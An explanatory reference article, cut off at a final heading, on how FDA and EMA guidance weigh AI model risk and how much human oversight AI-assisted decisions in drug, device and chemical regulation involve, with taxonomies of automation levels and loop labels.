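# How oversight scales with human involvement in AI-assisted regulatory science

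## Where AI enters regulatory decisions

Regulatory science comprises the methods, standards and evidence that people use to judge whether medicines, medical devices, foods and chemicals are safe, effective and well made. Drug companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce data for regulators, manufacturers build it into devices, and regulators' own staff use it to search and summarise files. Each use divides the judgement between people and software. At one end of the range, a scientist reads an AI summary and then makes up her own mind; at the other, software acts without anyone following the individual case. Checks that suit the scientist would be nearly useless for software running alone, which needs checks that would waste much of her time.

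Regulatory science has no single agreed definition. In *Building a National Framework for the Establishment of Regulatory Science* (2011), the US National Academies found no official definition from any US regulator, so they collected working ones, such as US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Commissioner Margaret Hamburg's "the science and tools we use to assess and evaluate a product's safety". The FDA now has its own definition, in *Focus Areas of Regulatory Science*, which emphasizes developing new tools and standards for assessing products. In its *Regulatory science strategy*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) defines the field more broadly, as all the scientific disciplines, including social sciences, that inform decisions about a medicine throughout its life. The broader definition fits AI better, because AI tools are used in routine assessment as well as in new methods.

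The FDA's reach is unusually broad. It oversees drugs, devices, food, cosmetics and tobacco, which together account for about 20 cents of every dollar US consumers spend, and has some 18,000 employees. The EMA regulates human and veterinary medicines and shares the work with national agencies in EU member states. The EU also has the European Chemicals Agency and the European Food Safety Authority, while in the US the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pesticides and industrial chemicals. On its website, the FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence", a new name for the same technology that a September 2026 executive order introduced across federal agencies.

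### Company evidence, products and the regulator's own review

Between 2016 and January 2025, the FDA handled more than 500 drug and biological submissions with AI components. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the agency's draft guidance for drug makers, gives the example of a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor (the company responsible for the trial) now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The model's prediction alone determines who goes home, without a doctor's judgment. People are involved less directly, with the sponsor's staff building and testing the model and FDA reviewers judging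 whether the evidence for it is good enough.

Chemical safety has kept people more closely involved in decisions. Toxicologists look for micronuclei, small fragments found in cells with damaged DNA, and counting them under a microscope is slow. Image software can find and count them, and a toxicologist then decides what the count means for the substance. *Building trust in the integration of artificial intelligence into chemical risk assessment* (Gant, Boxall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in every accepted use of AI in the field so far, software processes the data and people make the decision.

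That distinction may not last long. Gant and colleagues give the example of AnimalGAN, a generative model trained on results from 6,442 rats and 110 substances, which produces synthetic blood-test results for rats. For 28 substances from a separate database, its output was indistinguishable from the experimental data. If regulators came to accept such output, "data processing" would be a poor name for it. A toxicologist would still make the decision, but would base it on generated data instead of an experiment.

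When the AI is part of a product, the human involved is usually a clinician or a patient, who works for neither the manufacturer nor the regulator. For example, when software marks a suspected bleed on a brain scan, a radiologist checks the mark against the scan and agrees or overrules it. Other products could leave the clinician less to do. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the FDA has floated a risk scale for devices with generative AI, from software that gives nondirective information to software that takes clinical action autonomously. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the autonomous end of the scale was still hypothetical.

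Regulators also use AI when they review what companies have submitted. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, EMA staff can use a tool called Scientific Explorer to search past scientific advice and, since 2025, initial applications for marketing authorisation. FDA staff have a language-model assistant, Elsa, which *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes as helping them write and summarise reports. A human assessor still reads the search results and uses their own judgement to write the assessment, but cannot weigh a precedent that the search missed.

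The FDA can scrutinize the same AI technology differently depending on where it is used. For a device that contains AI, the agency evaluates the algorithm directly. Singh, Zhou and Auclair (2025) point out in *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI* that for a drug AI helped to develop, the agency evaluates the safety and efficacy of the finished drug and treats the AI as part of the development process. The FDA's draft for drug makers narrows that gap by proposing that companies also supply evidence about the model, but only where its output supports a decision on safety, effectiveness or quality.

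### Context of use

Whether an AI model is good enough depends on its use. The FDA calls this the context of use, meaning the "specific role and scope" of the model in answering one regulatory question. The role is what the model's output is used to do, and the scope is how far that output settles the question. For Drug A, the role is to sort participants into low and high risk, and the scope is total because the output alone determines who stays in hospital.

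The draft's second hypothetical case is set in a factory and has a different outcome. The maker of Drug B, an injectable medicine in multidose vials, wants an AI system to check images of every vial and identify those with the wrong fill volume. Staff also independently measure the volume in a sample from each batch, so the system is not the sole basis for releasing the product. If the maker stopped measuring samples, the context of use would change, and so would the amount of evidence the FDA could reasonably want, even though the cameras, software and error rate would stay the same.

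The FDA counts as regulatory decisions both its own determinations, such as a ruling on an application, and the actions that companies take to comply with its rules. For Drug B, releasing a batch of vials qualifies, even though no FDA official looks at them.

In a statement of context of use, the FDA asks the company to explain how it will use the model's output and whether it will also use other information, such as animal or clinical studies. The agency does not ask at that step who will review the output or what power they will have to overrule it. A careful company would include this when explaining how it will use the output, but a company could omit it and still follow the text.

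The draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes what the FDA calls operational efficiencies, such as drafting a regulatory submission, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It is not obvious how that condition applies to a writing tool that misstates a trial result in a summary, since the trial's data remain sound but the reviewer reads something false. The FDA advises companies that are unsure whether a use is covered to ask early.

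Before the FDA used the concept for AI, it applied it to biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of the body's response to a drug. In a March 2026 draft, it also applied the concept to test methods that replace animals (National Law Review, *Beyond Animal Testing*, 2026). Singh and colleagues doubt that the concept will transfer cleanly to AI. They argue that regulators work from precedent, and that there is none for a protein that AI designed from scratch, with simulated safety data in place of animal studies. Reviewers might refuse it because there is no established framework, or proceed under uncertainty and ask for more evidence, which slows access. They seem right about the difficulty but a little too critical of the concept. A company can fairly easily state the role and scope of a wholly new model, but nobody can yet tell it how much evidence will be enough.

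### What binds and what does not

The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug submissions is not legally binding. Much of the other official writing on AI in this field isn't binding either, so the type of document matters as much as its wording.

In the US, binding law consists of statutes, chiefly the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the regulations that the FDA issues under them. In the EU, it consists of directives, regulations and decisions, along with national rules. EU law includes the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 (EMA, *2025 AI Observatory report*, 2026).

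Final guidance is a regulator's settled view of how to satisfy the law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), it binds neither the public nor the FDA, and a company may use another approach that meets the statute and regulations. FDA employees, however, may depart from guidance only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence", so final guidance is a fair predictor of how a reviewer will act. The FDA may not write "must" or "required" in guidance except to describe an existing legal requirement, and its "should" means a recommendation. A company that finds an official treating guidance as binding can complain to that official's supervisor and, if necessary, to an ombudsman.

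For new interpretations or complex science, the FDA publishes draft guidance as a proposal, invites comments, and then issues a final version or another draft. Its AI guidance for drug makers is labelled "Not for implementation" and was still listed as a draft in July 2026, a year and a half after it came out. That is not unusually slow. According to Pollard, Mikson and colleagues (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, the FDA proposed a framework for software that drug makers distribute alongside a prescription medicine in 2018, issued a draft in 2023 and finished in October 2026. They found no significant change between the draft and the final version, so companies have reason to read drafts closely even though they need not follow them.

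The AI draft may be harder to finalize. By July 2026 the FDA had lost its commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer. Bilodeau quotes Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as its contact at the FDA's drug centre, as saying it was now unclear who was leading AI efforts across the agency.

Discussion papers come before draft guidance. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA published in August 2026, is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no policy change, sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Such papers can still influence later guidance. Two from May 2023 drew more than 800 comments, which the FDA used in writing its January 2025 draft.

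European documents follow a similar order with different names. The EMA's *Procedure for European Union Guidelines and Related Documents* (2009) describes guidelines as "soft law". They have no legal force, but some are "quasi-binding" because they specify how to meet a legal duty, and a company that departs from one must justify doing so. A reflection paper sets out the agency's view on an issue and carries less weight. The EMA's main text on AI, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle*, is a reflection paper, but the agency's website files it as a "scientific guideline". Under the 2009 procedure, a document without a basis in legislation should not be called a guideline.

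Firmer European texts are planned. According to minutes of a June 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026), Annex 22, the AI annex to the EU's manufacturing guidelines, is due in early 2027, and a public consultation on AI in drug-safety monitoring is due in the second quarter of that year. The EMA and FDA have also agreed on ten joint principles for AI in medicines, which heise online's *EMA and FDA present guidelines for AI in drug development* (2026) describes as a framework for work from development to monitoring after approval. Such principles have no legal force of their own.

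### The 2024 summit and its open question

Regulators had discussed the human role in these decisions before most of these documents existed. In 2024, the FDA hosted the yearly summit of the Global Coalition for Regulatory Science Research, a group of 16 agencies from 11 countries and the EU. Around 200 people from regulators, industry and universities attended over three days, including more than 50 international participants from 15 countries. In one of the seven sessions, a panel and the audience discussed whether regulatory science was ready for AI.

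*Is regulatory science ready for artificial intelligence?* (Hartung, Whelan and colleagues, 2025) reports on the summit. Thomas Hartung is a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University, and Maurice Whelan works at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their co-authors were Weida Tong of the FDA's toxicology research centre and Robert Califf, who opened the summit as FDA commissioner.

The session proposed a "co-pilot" approach, in which agencies would introduce AI gradually to supplement human expertise rather than replace it. Staff would check the outputs against expert judgement and expand the use of AI as they became more comfortable with it and the tools improved. Hartung and colleagues suggest starting with information retrieval and synthesis, where the gains are easy to show and the risk is small, and testing further uses in controlled settings called "regulatory sandboxes".

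This is a sensible way to start. But it depends on experts who still do the task themselves, since their judgement is the standard for comparison, and an agency that has handed a task over will have fewer of them each year. It also has no stopping point. "As comfort grows" is a poor criterion for giving software more to do, because people can grow comfortable with a tool that is wrong in ways they have not noticed.

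The paper describes a panel discussion and was written mostly by people who sat on the panel. It is a good guide to what senior regulators thought in 2024, but it does not test whether a co-pilot arrangement works. Gant and colleagues' paper came out of an October 2024 workshop held by ECETOC, a chemical-industry research body, where participants similarly saw AI as an aid to human judgement. This agreement adds less support than it might, because Hartung co-wrote both papers.

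Participants at the summit agreed that trust mattered most but could not agree on what makes an AI system trustworthy, even with a proposed list of five attributes, the TREAT principle. They also did not settle what role humans should play. Hartung and colleagues want "meaningful human oversight" to be defined carefully, taking into account the regulator and the companies, health professionals and members of the public affected by its decisions. They call it "a key challenge" to determine how much human involvement would keep someone accountable and maintain those groups' confidence without giving up the benefits of AI, but they offer no method for doing so.

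## How the degree of human involvement is classified

Deciding how much human involvement a decision needs requires a way to classify how much it already has. Engineers faced this problem decades before drug regulators did. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes a ten-level scale for how much a computer helps the operators of remote-controlled underwater vehicles find and pick up objects. Others have since adopted, revised and criticized the scale.

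### Ten levels and four stages

The version that people now usually cite comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In outline, it runs:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
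5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. The computer decides and acts without any reference to the person.

The important step is from level 5 to level 6. If the operator doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5, but at level 6 it waits a while and then goes ahead. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns after the computer has acted, which may help to repair a mistake but can't prevent it.

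A single number can't describe the level of automation in most work, because the work has several steps and each may be automated to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each stage its own level of automation.

Suppose a reviewer at the FDA has to judge whether a new drug injures the liver. Software could pull every liver test from the company's trial data without anyone asking, which would put the gathering stage near the top of the scale. It could also pick out the patients whose enzyme and bilirubin results both rose, a known warning sign of serious liver injury, so the analysis stage would be almost as automated. The reviewer would then read those patients' histories and decide whether the drug was the cause, with no suggestion from the software, which would put the decision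 stage at level 1. If she also wrote and sent the request for a warning on the label, the last stage would be at level 1 too.

No single number describes this arrangement. An average of about 5 would describe software that proposes verdicts for her to approve, and this software does not. "The human decides" is true but a little misleading, since she sees only the patients the software flagged. If one trial site recorded bilirubin in a different unit and the software skipped those results, she would never read those patients' histories. People can also handle the early stage and software the final one, as when an agency has staff check by hand whether each application is complete but has software send the rejection letters.

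Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes the remark in a 2020 paper on the STS Roundtable website. He objects that on a one-dimensional scale, more automation must mean less human control. The liver review supports his objection, because a reviewer whose software does the searching has more time to read histories and so has more control over the decision. Shneiderman also thinks the four stages still treat full automation as the goal. That seems unfair, since the stages are separated so that a designer can leave any of them to a person.

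### In, on and out of the loop

Writing on AI oversight mostly classifies human involvement with labels such as "human in the loop" instead of numbers. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani and colleagues, 2021) says the word "loop" may come from control theory, where a system continually measures its state and adjusts towards a target. In 2019, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI named three forms of oversight in its ethics guidelines: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

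*Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* gives the usual definitions. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A human on the loop can intervene during design or monitors the system while it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and can decide when and how to step in. Systems in which nobody intervenes are commonly labelled out of the loop. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, give the example of a fully automated section of a car assembly line.

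These definitions do not distinguish between being able to intervene in a decision and having to approve it. Someone who could stop every decision but never looks at any of them still counts as being in the loop. Authors have addressed this problem in different ways.

In drug manufacturing, *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments* (GMP is good manufacturing practice) reserves "in the loop" for decisions that need explicit human approval and uses "on the loop" for a system that runs by itself under supervision. Drug-safety monitoring uses the terms more loosely. In the minutes of a June 2025 meeting, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2025) listed human oversight "in-the-loop, on-the-loop, or in-command" among its principles for AI. RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* quotes definitions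 from a CIOMS working group's draft report, the final version of which is *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (CIOMS, 2025). In the draft, a decision made in the loop results from "a human-machine interaction", while on the loop means that the machine reaches a result that a human then checks. That definition of on the loop would cover a check made before the result takes effect, which drug manufacturers would call in the loop.

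Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, describe a system they built for British planning offices. It finds personal details in documents and removes nothing until an officer has confirmed each item. They call this "AI in the loop" and use "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI does the work and passes only exceptions or doubtful cases to a person. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, classify that second arrangement as "human on the loop" or "automated", and keep "in the loop" for tools whose output a member of staff reviews before using it.

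Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 134 studies and found no standard terminology. They list several other labels, including over the loop (people set the system's goals and limits), under the loop (the AI controls or influences what people do) and along the loop (people and AI do related tasks side by side). They use "in the loop" both for one specific arrangement alongside these and for any system in which human input affects how a model is developed, used, supervised or governed. In the broad sense, software that now runs alone would qualify if people had helped to train it.

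Sources disagree about whether "in command" means the most or the least human involvement. Kowald and colleagues rank it first for human involvement, but they describe it as high-level management of when and how to use a system. Their example is a regulator that sets ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare. They rank "in the loop" lower, although their example of it, a doctor who reviews the AI's suggestion and decides on the diagnosis, has far more say in each case than the regulator.

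*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) treats "in command" as the tightest control and prescribes it for the highest risks. In its example, an AI system predicts safety risks in a clinical trial, and a researcher approves, changes or rejects each recommendation. Its example of "in the loop" is a researcher who reviews the participants that an AI system selected for a trial, and it is hard to see how this researcher has less control than the first. Elsewhere, the paper uses "in command" in the remote sense, describing it as "governance-level accountability", in which people keep authority over a system's objectives.

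The confusion can affect which level of oversight people ask for. Malin, Fleiß and Thalmann (2025), in *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, offered a small group of workers' representatives three levels of oversight for AI in personnel decisions. The low level was "in the loop", where a person authorises every decision, and the high level was "in command". The group preferred "in command", but one member explained that a human should always be able to overrule the AI at every step, which is close to the definition of "in the loop". Each level included the ones below it, so the group may have wanted both.

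When a drug company tells a regulator that it keeps a human in the loop, the regulator still doesn't know how much of the work a person checks. A pharmacist might approve every one of 5,000 cases, or only the 50 that the software flagged.

### Positions instead of boxes

Even with agreed definitions, a system can fall between two labels, and its position can change while its label stays the same. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) proposes describing systems by their positions on three continuous scales. Decision authority is how far the AI, rather than a person, makes the decision. Process autonomy is how far the system runs without human involvement. Accountability configuration is how responsibility for the outcome is divided between people and AI.

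A system can be high on one scale and low on another. Engin notes that many banks let fraud-detection software run largely by itself but tightly limit what it may decide. Drug B's imaging system can likewise run without an operator but does not decide on its own whether a batch is released. Engin's sketch of different sectors shows the opposite pattern for regulators, with AI making routine decisions under tight process controls. The sketch is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it fits chemical safety poorly, because Gant and colleagues found that software there processes data while people make the decisions.

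Although the scales are continuous, Engin argues that at certain points the requirements change in kind. There are four main thresholds:

- From verification to delegation: people stop checking every output and check a sample instead, as when a tax authority replaces full review with audits.
- From process to outcome: people can no longer follow how the system works, so they have to judge it by its results.
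- From information to authority: the system stops informing a decision and starts making it.
- From individual to collective: several systems interact, so testing each one separately is no longer enough.

Moving from verification to delegation is a change in kind, because people check a sample of outputs instead of all of them. The checker can no longer say that someone has looked at each output, only that about a certain share of them are right. That claim needs a sound sampling method and rules for when to return to full review, neither of which mattered when every output was checked. Reducing the share checked from 70 to 60 per cent, by contrast, mainly changes the workload.

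Engin's framework is theoretical, based on earlier scholarship and experience of governance work in several sectors. Nobody has followed real systems over time to see whether the thresholds fall where Engin puts them. Engin also acknowledges that there are no validated measures of authority, autonomy or accountability.

The best argument in *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) is that a system's role can drift after it has been classified. The paper describes credit-scoring tools that lenders classified as decision support. Over time, staff deferred to the scores more and more, until the scores determined the decisions in practice. Someone who tracked decision authority, for example by counting how often staff overruled a score, would have noticed this shift early, while a rule based on the original classification would have missed it. An assessor at a medicines agency could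 likewise come to defer to a summarising tool that is nearly always right.

Positions on a continuous scale are much less useful for writing rules. A company has to know before it files whether it owes the regulator a given piece of evidence, and an inspector who alleges a breach has to show that the company crossed a line. A description such as "somewhat more autonomous than last year" helps neither of them. Engin and Hand acknowledge that categories are essential for decision-making and warn that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty. They propose drawing lines on the continuous scales and moving them when circumstances change, as lenders do with credit scores. They also point to body mass index, a continuous measure on which 25 marks the start of "overweight" and 30 the start of "obese".

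That comparison overstates how consistent the framework's scores are likely to be. Two doctors who weigh and measure the same patient will get nearly the same number, but two inspectors scoring the same system's decision authority might differ enough to put it on different sides of a threshold.

Fixed categories also cause problems when their boundaries are vague. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign human in the loop to medium and medium-high risks, and human on the loop to "low- to medium-risk applications", so a company with a medium-risk tool could argue for either. An enforceable category has to rest on facts that an outsider can check, and someone has to recheck them when the system or its use changes. Engin's scales are more useful for this rechecking, because they can show when a system is nearing a boundary.

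### Four levels and the facts that assign them

The four levels below are this reference's own labels and have no legal force. They are based on how much is left for a person to do, unlike the FDA's proposed scale for generative-AI devices, which is based on what the software does.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Nearest loop label | Nearest of the ten levels |
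|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Informs | Makes the decision | There is no decision | None settled | 2 to 4 |
| Approval | Proposes a decision | Approves or rejects each case | The proposal waits | In the loop | 5 |
| Supervised | Acts | Watches and can intervene | The action goes ahead | On the loop | 6 and 7 |
| Autonomous | Acts | Does not follow individual cases | The action goes ahead | Out of the loop | 8 to 10 |

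The assistive and approval levels differ in whether the person has to produce an answer or only accept one. A reviewer who reads an AI summary and writes her own assessment is working at the assistive level. If the software drafts the whole assessment, including the conclusion, and she signs it, she is working at the approval level, however carefully she reads the draft.

Five facts determine how a system is classified: who starts the action, who can stop it, how much time they have to stop it, whether the action can be undone, and how many cases one person covers. The first is the easiest to establish, because an inspector can ask what happens when the responsible person is on holiday. If the work piles up, the system is assistive or approval-based. If the work continues, the system is supervised or autonomous, depending on the other four facts.

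Whoever has the power to stop an action must be able to see the case and step in without permission. For Drug A, a model's prediction alone is enough to send trial participants home, so the discharge decision is autonomous. With the same model, the decision would be classified as supervised if a doctor on the ward saw each prediction and could keep a participant in, and as approval if nobody could leave until the doctor agreed.

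A person's power to stop an AI system can be useless if they have too little time to use it. Engin and Hand mention high-frequency trading, where decisions come too fast for meaningful human intervention. Most drug review is slow enough that this doesn't matter, but factories are faster. An operator can halt a filling line but may not have time to judge the vial passing the camera. In that case, the operator supervises the line, but the system decides about the vial autonomously.

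Review after the event can make a system supervised only if the reviewer can still correct the mistake, so how late a check can come depends on whether the action can be undone. Poursoltan and colleagues count review after the event as a form of human oversight, and one of their tests for it is whether staff detect errors "while corrective action remains possible". An audit the next morning is soon enough to fix a misfiled document but too late to help a participant who has a severe reaction at home.

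Companies can leave out the number of cases per person more easily than any other fact. Someone who works eight hours without a break and covers 2,000 cases has about 14 seconds for each. At 20 cases a day, the same person has 24 minutes for each, yet the job title and written procedure could be identical. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which automation left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". How well people perform in such jobs is a separate question from which level the job belongs to. But at some volume nobody is following individual cases any more, and the system has become autonomous even if the written procedure classifies it differently.

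Supervision requires all of these conditions at once. For example, a person with the authority to stop an action cannot supervise it without the time to do so. When the facts support different levels, the safer classification is the one with less human involvement, because it does not credit the company with a check that may not happen.

The level of human involvement applies to a decision rather than a product, just as the FDA judges a model for one context of use. Drug B's imaging system could be assistive for the release of a batch, if a member of staff weighs its results against the sample measurements, and autonomous for a single vial, if the line discards whatever the camera rejects. The same is true of systems that refer only exceptions to people. Poursoltan and colleagues describe conversational software that calls patients and refers some of the conversations to clinical staff, who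 decide what to do about those patients. If nobody reviews the other calls, the software handles them autonomously, including any it should have referred but did not.

Short descriptions of a system often lack the detail needed to determine its level. Poursoltan and colleagues also mention a programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill prescriptions. From this description alone, the programme could be approval, supervised or autonomous. Classifying it requires knowing whether a doctor or pharmacist sees each refill before the patient collects it, whether that person can refuse it, and how many refills they handle in a day.

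## How the human role sets the evidence required

Before the FDA relies on an AI model's output in a decision about a medicine, it wants evidence that the output can be trusted. The amount of evidence depends on two ratings, neither of which directly measures how much of the decision is left to people. Human involvement affects the ratings only by changing how much weight the model's output carries relative to other evidence. A company could therefore lower a model's rated risk by adding a reviewer who has no effect on the decision.

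### Seven steps

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for drug makers describes how a company can establish a model's credibility, which means trust in its output for one context of use, earned through evidence. The guidance was still a draft on 24 August 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from a law firm. In the draft, the company should:

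1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

For Drug A, the question is which trial participants are at low enough risk to skip monitoring in hospital. For Drug B, it is whether the vials meet the fill volume specification. The exact wording of the question matters because step 3 rates the harm of answering it wrongly.

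Most of the work is in step 4. The company describes the model's inputs, outputs and structure, and explains why it chose that kind of model. It then describes the training data, which the model learned from, and the tuning data, which developers use to compare a few trained versions. Both datasets should be reliable and relevant to the model's intended use. Finally, the company tests the finished model on data not used to develop it, such as data from a different clinical trial or different production batches. It reports each performance measure with a confidence interval.

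The FDA scales these requests to the model risk. It may want only minimal information for some low-risk models, but everything on the list and more for high-risk ones. High-risk models should also meet stricter performance criteria, but the agency gives no figures. It stops working through Drug A and Drug B after step 3 because, it says, the right tests depend on details of each development programme. The sponsor of Drug A therefore learns that its model is high-risk, but not what error rate would be acceptable or how many participants the test data should include. To find out, the sponsor has to meet the FDA, which "strongly encourages" companies to do so early.

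The drug industry trade groups PhRMA and BIO supported the risk-based approach but wanted to know how it would apply to different kinds of AI tool, according to The Pharma Letter's *Drugmakers call for clarity as FDA reviews AI use in drug development*. The article also reported warnings that key elements were too vague to be workable. That complaint is fair, though any single error rate would be wrong for most uses.

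In steps 5 and 6, the company carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA, and writes a report. Depending on the use, the company includes the report in a submission or keeps it in case inspectors request it.

If the evidence is too weak, step 7 lets the company test the model more rigorously, add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or revise or give up the context of use. It can also "downgrade the model influence" by adding other kinds of evidence, so that less depends on the model. Adding a human reviewer can look like an easy way to do that.

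### Influence and consequence

The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision, and therefore to harm. The rating combines two factors, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes to answering the question, relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how probable the harm would be if the answer were wrong.

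A company rates the two factors independently, then combines them in a matrix where risk rises with either one. It should rate the consequence without considering how it uses the model. A wrong discharge in the Drug A trial would be just as dangerous if a doctor had made it alone.

The FDA's ratings for its two examples are:

| | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
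| Drug A: who can skip monitoring in hospital | High, because the model alone decides | High, because a participant could have a life-threatening reaction at home | High |
| Drug B: whether vials hold the right volume | Low, because staff also measure a sample from each batch | High, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors | Medium |

An underfilled vial might not yield the dose on its label, or a nurse might combine several vials to make up one dose. The sample measurements lower the risk because the manufacturer no longer relies on the cameras alone, but they do not make those errors less harmful.

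The low influence rating for Drug B is more lenient than it looks, because measuring a sample can easily miss a few underfilled vials. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials, the cameras wrongly pass 20 underfilled ones, and staff measure 50 vials chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes any of the 20 is about 1 − (1 − 50/10,000)^20, or just under 10 per cent. If a fault had left every vial short, the first measurement would reveal it. The sample is therefore good evidence about the batch as a whole but poor evidence about any single vial, for which the cameras are almost the only check. The FDA's question is whether "vials of Drug B" meet the specification, which could refer to the batch as a whole or to each vial. If it refers to each vial, the model's influence would be high, and so would the model risk.

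The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy found a different ambiguity. In comments reported by RAPS, the society for regulatory affairs professionals, it pointed out that both of the draft's examples concern risk to patients, although the draft's stated scope seems to include risk to the information behind a regulatory decision. For example, a model that misclassified tumour scans in a completed trial might harm no participants but could lead the FDA to approve a drug that does not work. The FDA could reasonably rate that consequence as high, but the draft gives companies no such example to follow.

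### When a reviewer lowers the risk only on paper

The FDA took the main ideas for its first three steps from ASME V&V40, an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. An engineer who simulates the stress on an implant can also test a real one, so it makes sense to ask how much the simulation counts compared with the bench test. The standard was not designed to measure how a person and software share a decision.

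A model's influence can therefore be high when a person makes the decision and low when nobody does. If a toxicologist's only evidence is a set of synthetic blood tests from AnimalGAN, she makes the decision herself, but the model's influence is as high as it can be. If the maker of Drug B replaced its staff with an automatic scale that weighed the same sample of vials, and let software release each batch when the scale and the cameras agreed, nobody would follow individual batches. The cameras' influence would still be low, because the scale would provide the same independent evidence as before.

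If a doctor in the Drug A trial examines each participant before deciding on discharge, she has evidence that the model lacks, and the model's influence falls. If she sees only the words "low risk" and signs, all the evidence still comes from the model, so by the FDA's definition its influence is unchanged.

However, the agency's explanation of the rating is looser than its definition. It calls the influence high because the model is the "sole determinant" of how a participant is monitored. A sponsor can argue that this is no longer true once a doctor has to sign. If the FDA accepted a low influence rating, Drug A would have the same combination of ratings as Drug B, and its model risk would drop from high to medium. The sponsor could then expect to provide less detail and meet less strict criteria, even though the same participants would be sent home.

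FDA reviewers could refuse the lower rating, since the draft leaves the assessment to the judgement of both the company and the agency. To do so, they would need to know what the doctor sees, how long she has and how often she disagrees with the model. The draft does not specifically call for any of this information.

Step 4 has a partial safeguard. If the context of use involves a "human in the loop", which the FDA doesn't define, the company should evaluate "the performance of the human-AI team" as well as the model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction, and the model labels five of those 50 as low risk. A doctor who accepts every label sends all five home, while a doctor who examines the participants might keep three of them in hospital. Testing the model alone would show 45 of 50 reactions predicted in both cases, but testing the team would show 45 with the first doctor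 and 48 with the second.

That comparison is the best evidence a sponsor could offer that its reviewer matters, but it would be more useful at step 3. In the draft, the sponsor rates the model's influence first, and how thoroughly it then evaluates the team depends on that rating. A reviewer who adds nothing can therefore lower the rating on paper and so reduce the scrutiny that would have exposed the problem. A simple fix would be to rate the model as if there were no reviewer until the team's results justified a lower rating.

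The draft also treats oversight as a result of the risk rating. Its scope section lists the "level of oversight" by the FDA, the sponsor or others among the activities that should be proportionate to model risk. That is sensible, but the reasoning is circular if the sponsor has already counted the same oversight when rating the risk.

### European and joint texts

The EMA's 2024 reflection paper classes a use of AI as high patient risk if it affects patients' safety, and as high regulatory impact if it substantially affects a regulator's decision. The second category covers the misclassified tumour scans, which the FDA's examples leave out. The EMA adds that the degree of risk depends on the context of use and the AI's influence, but it provides no matrix for combining them. The Drug A model would be high patient risk in any case, and a doctor's signature would be one of several considerations.

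The EMA explicitly expects close human supervision when companies use AI to draft, edit or translate product information, such as the leaflet in a medicine's box, because language models can produce plausible errors. Companies must check that the text is correct before they submit it. The EMA calls this "supervision", but it corresponds to the approval level because a person must accept the text before it is submitted. The FDA's draft generally excludes the writing of submissions from its scope, so a company that files in both places could have a specific duty to check AI-written text in Europe but no corresponding recommendation in the FDA's draft.

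The ten principles that the EMA and FDA published jointly in January 2026 are shorter and more general. They call for AI that is human-centric by design, and for validation and oversight in proportion to the context of use and the model risk. They also extend the idea of testing the team, since companies should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, without the FDA's condition that a human be in the loop. This is an improvement because an AI summary can also mislead someone who only reads it. But the principles do not specify when a person must approve an output before it takes effect, or what would show that the approval was real.

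### A grid for generative AI devices

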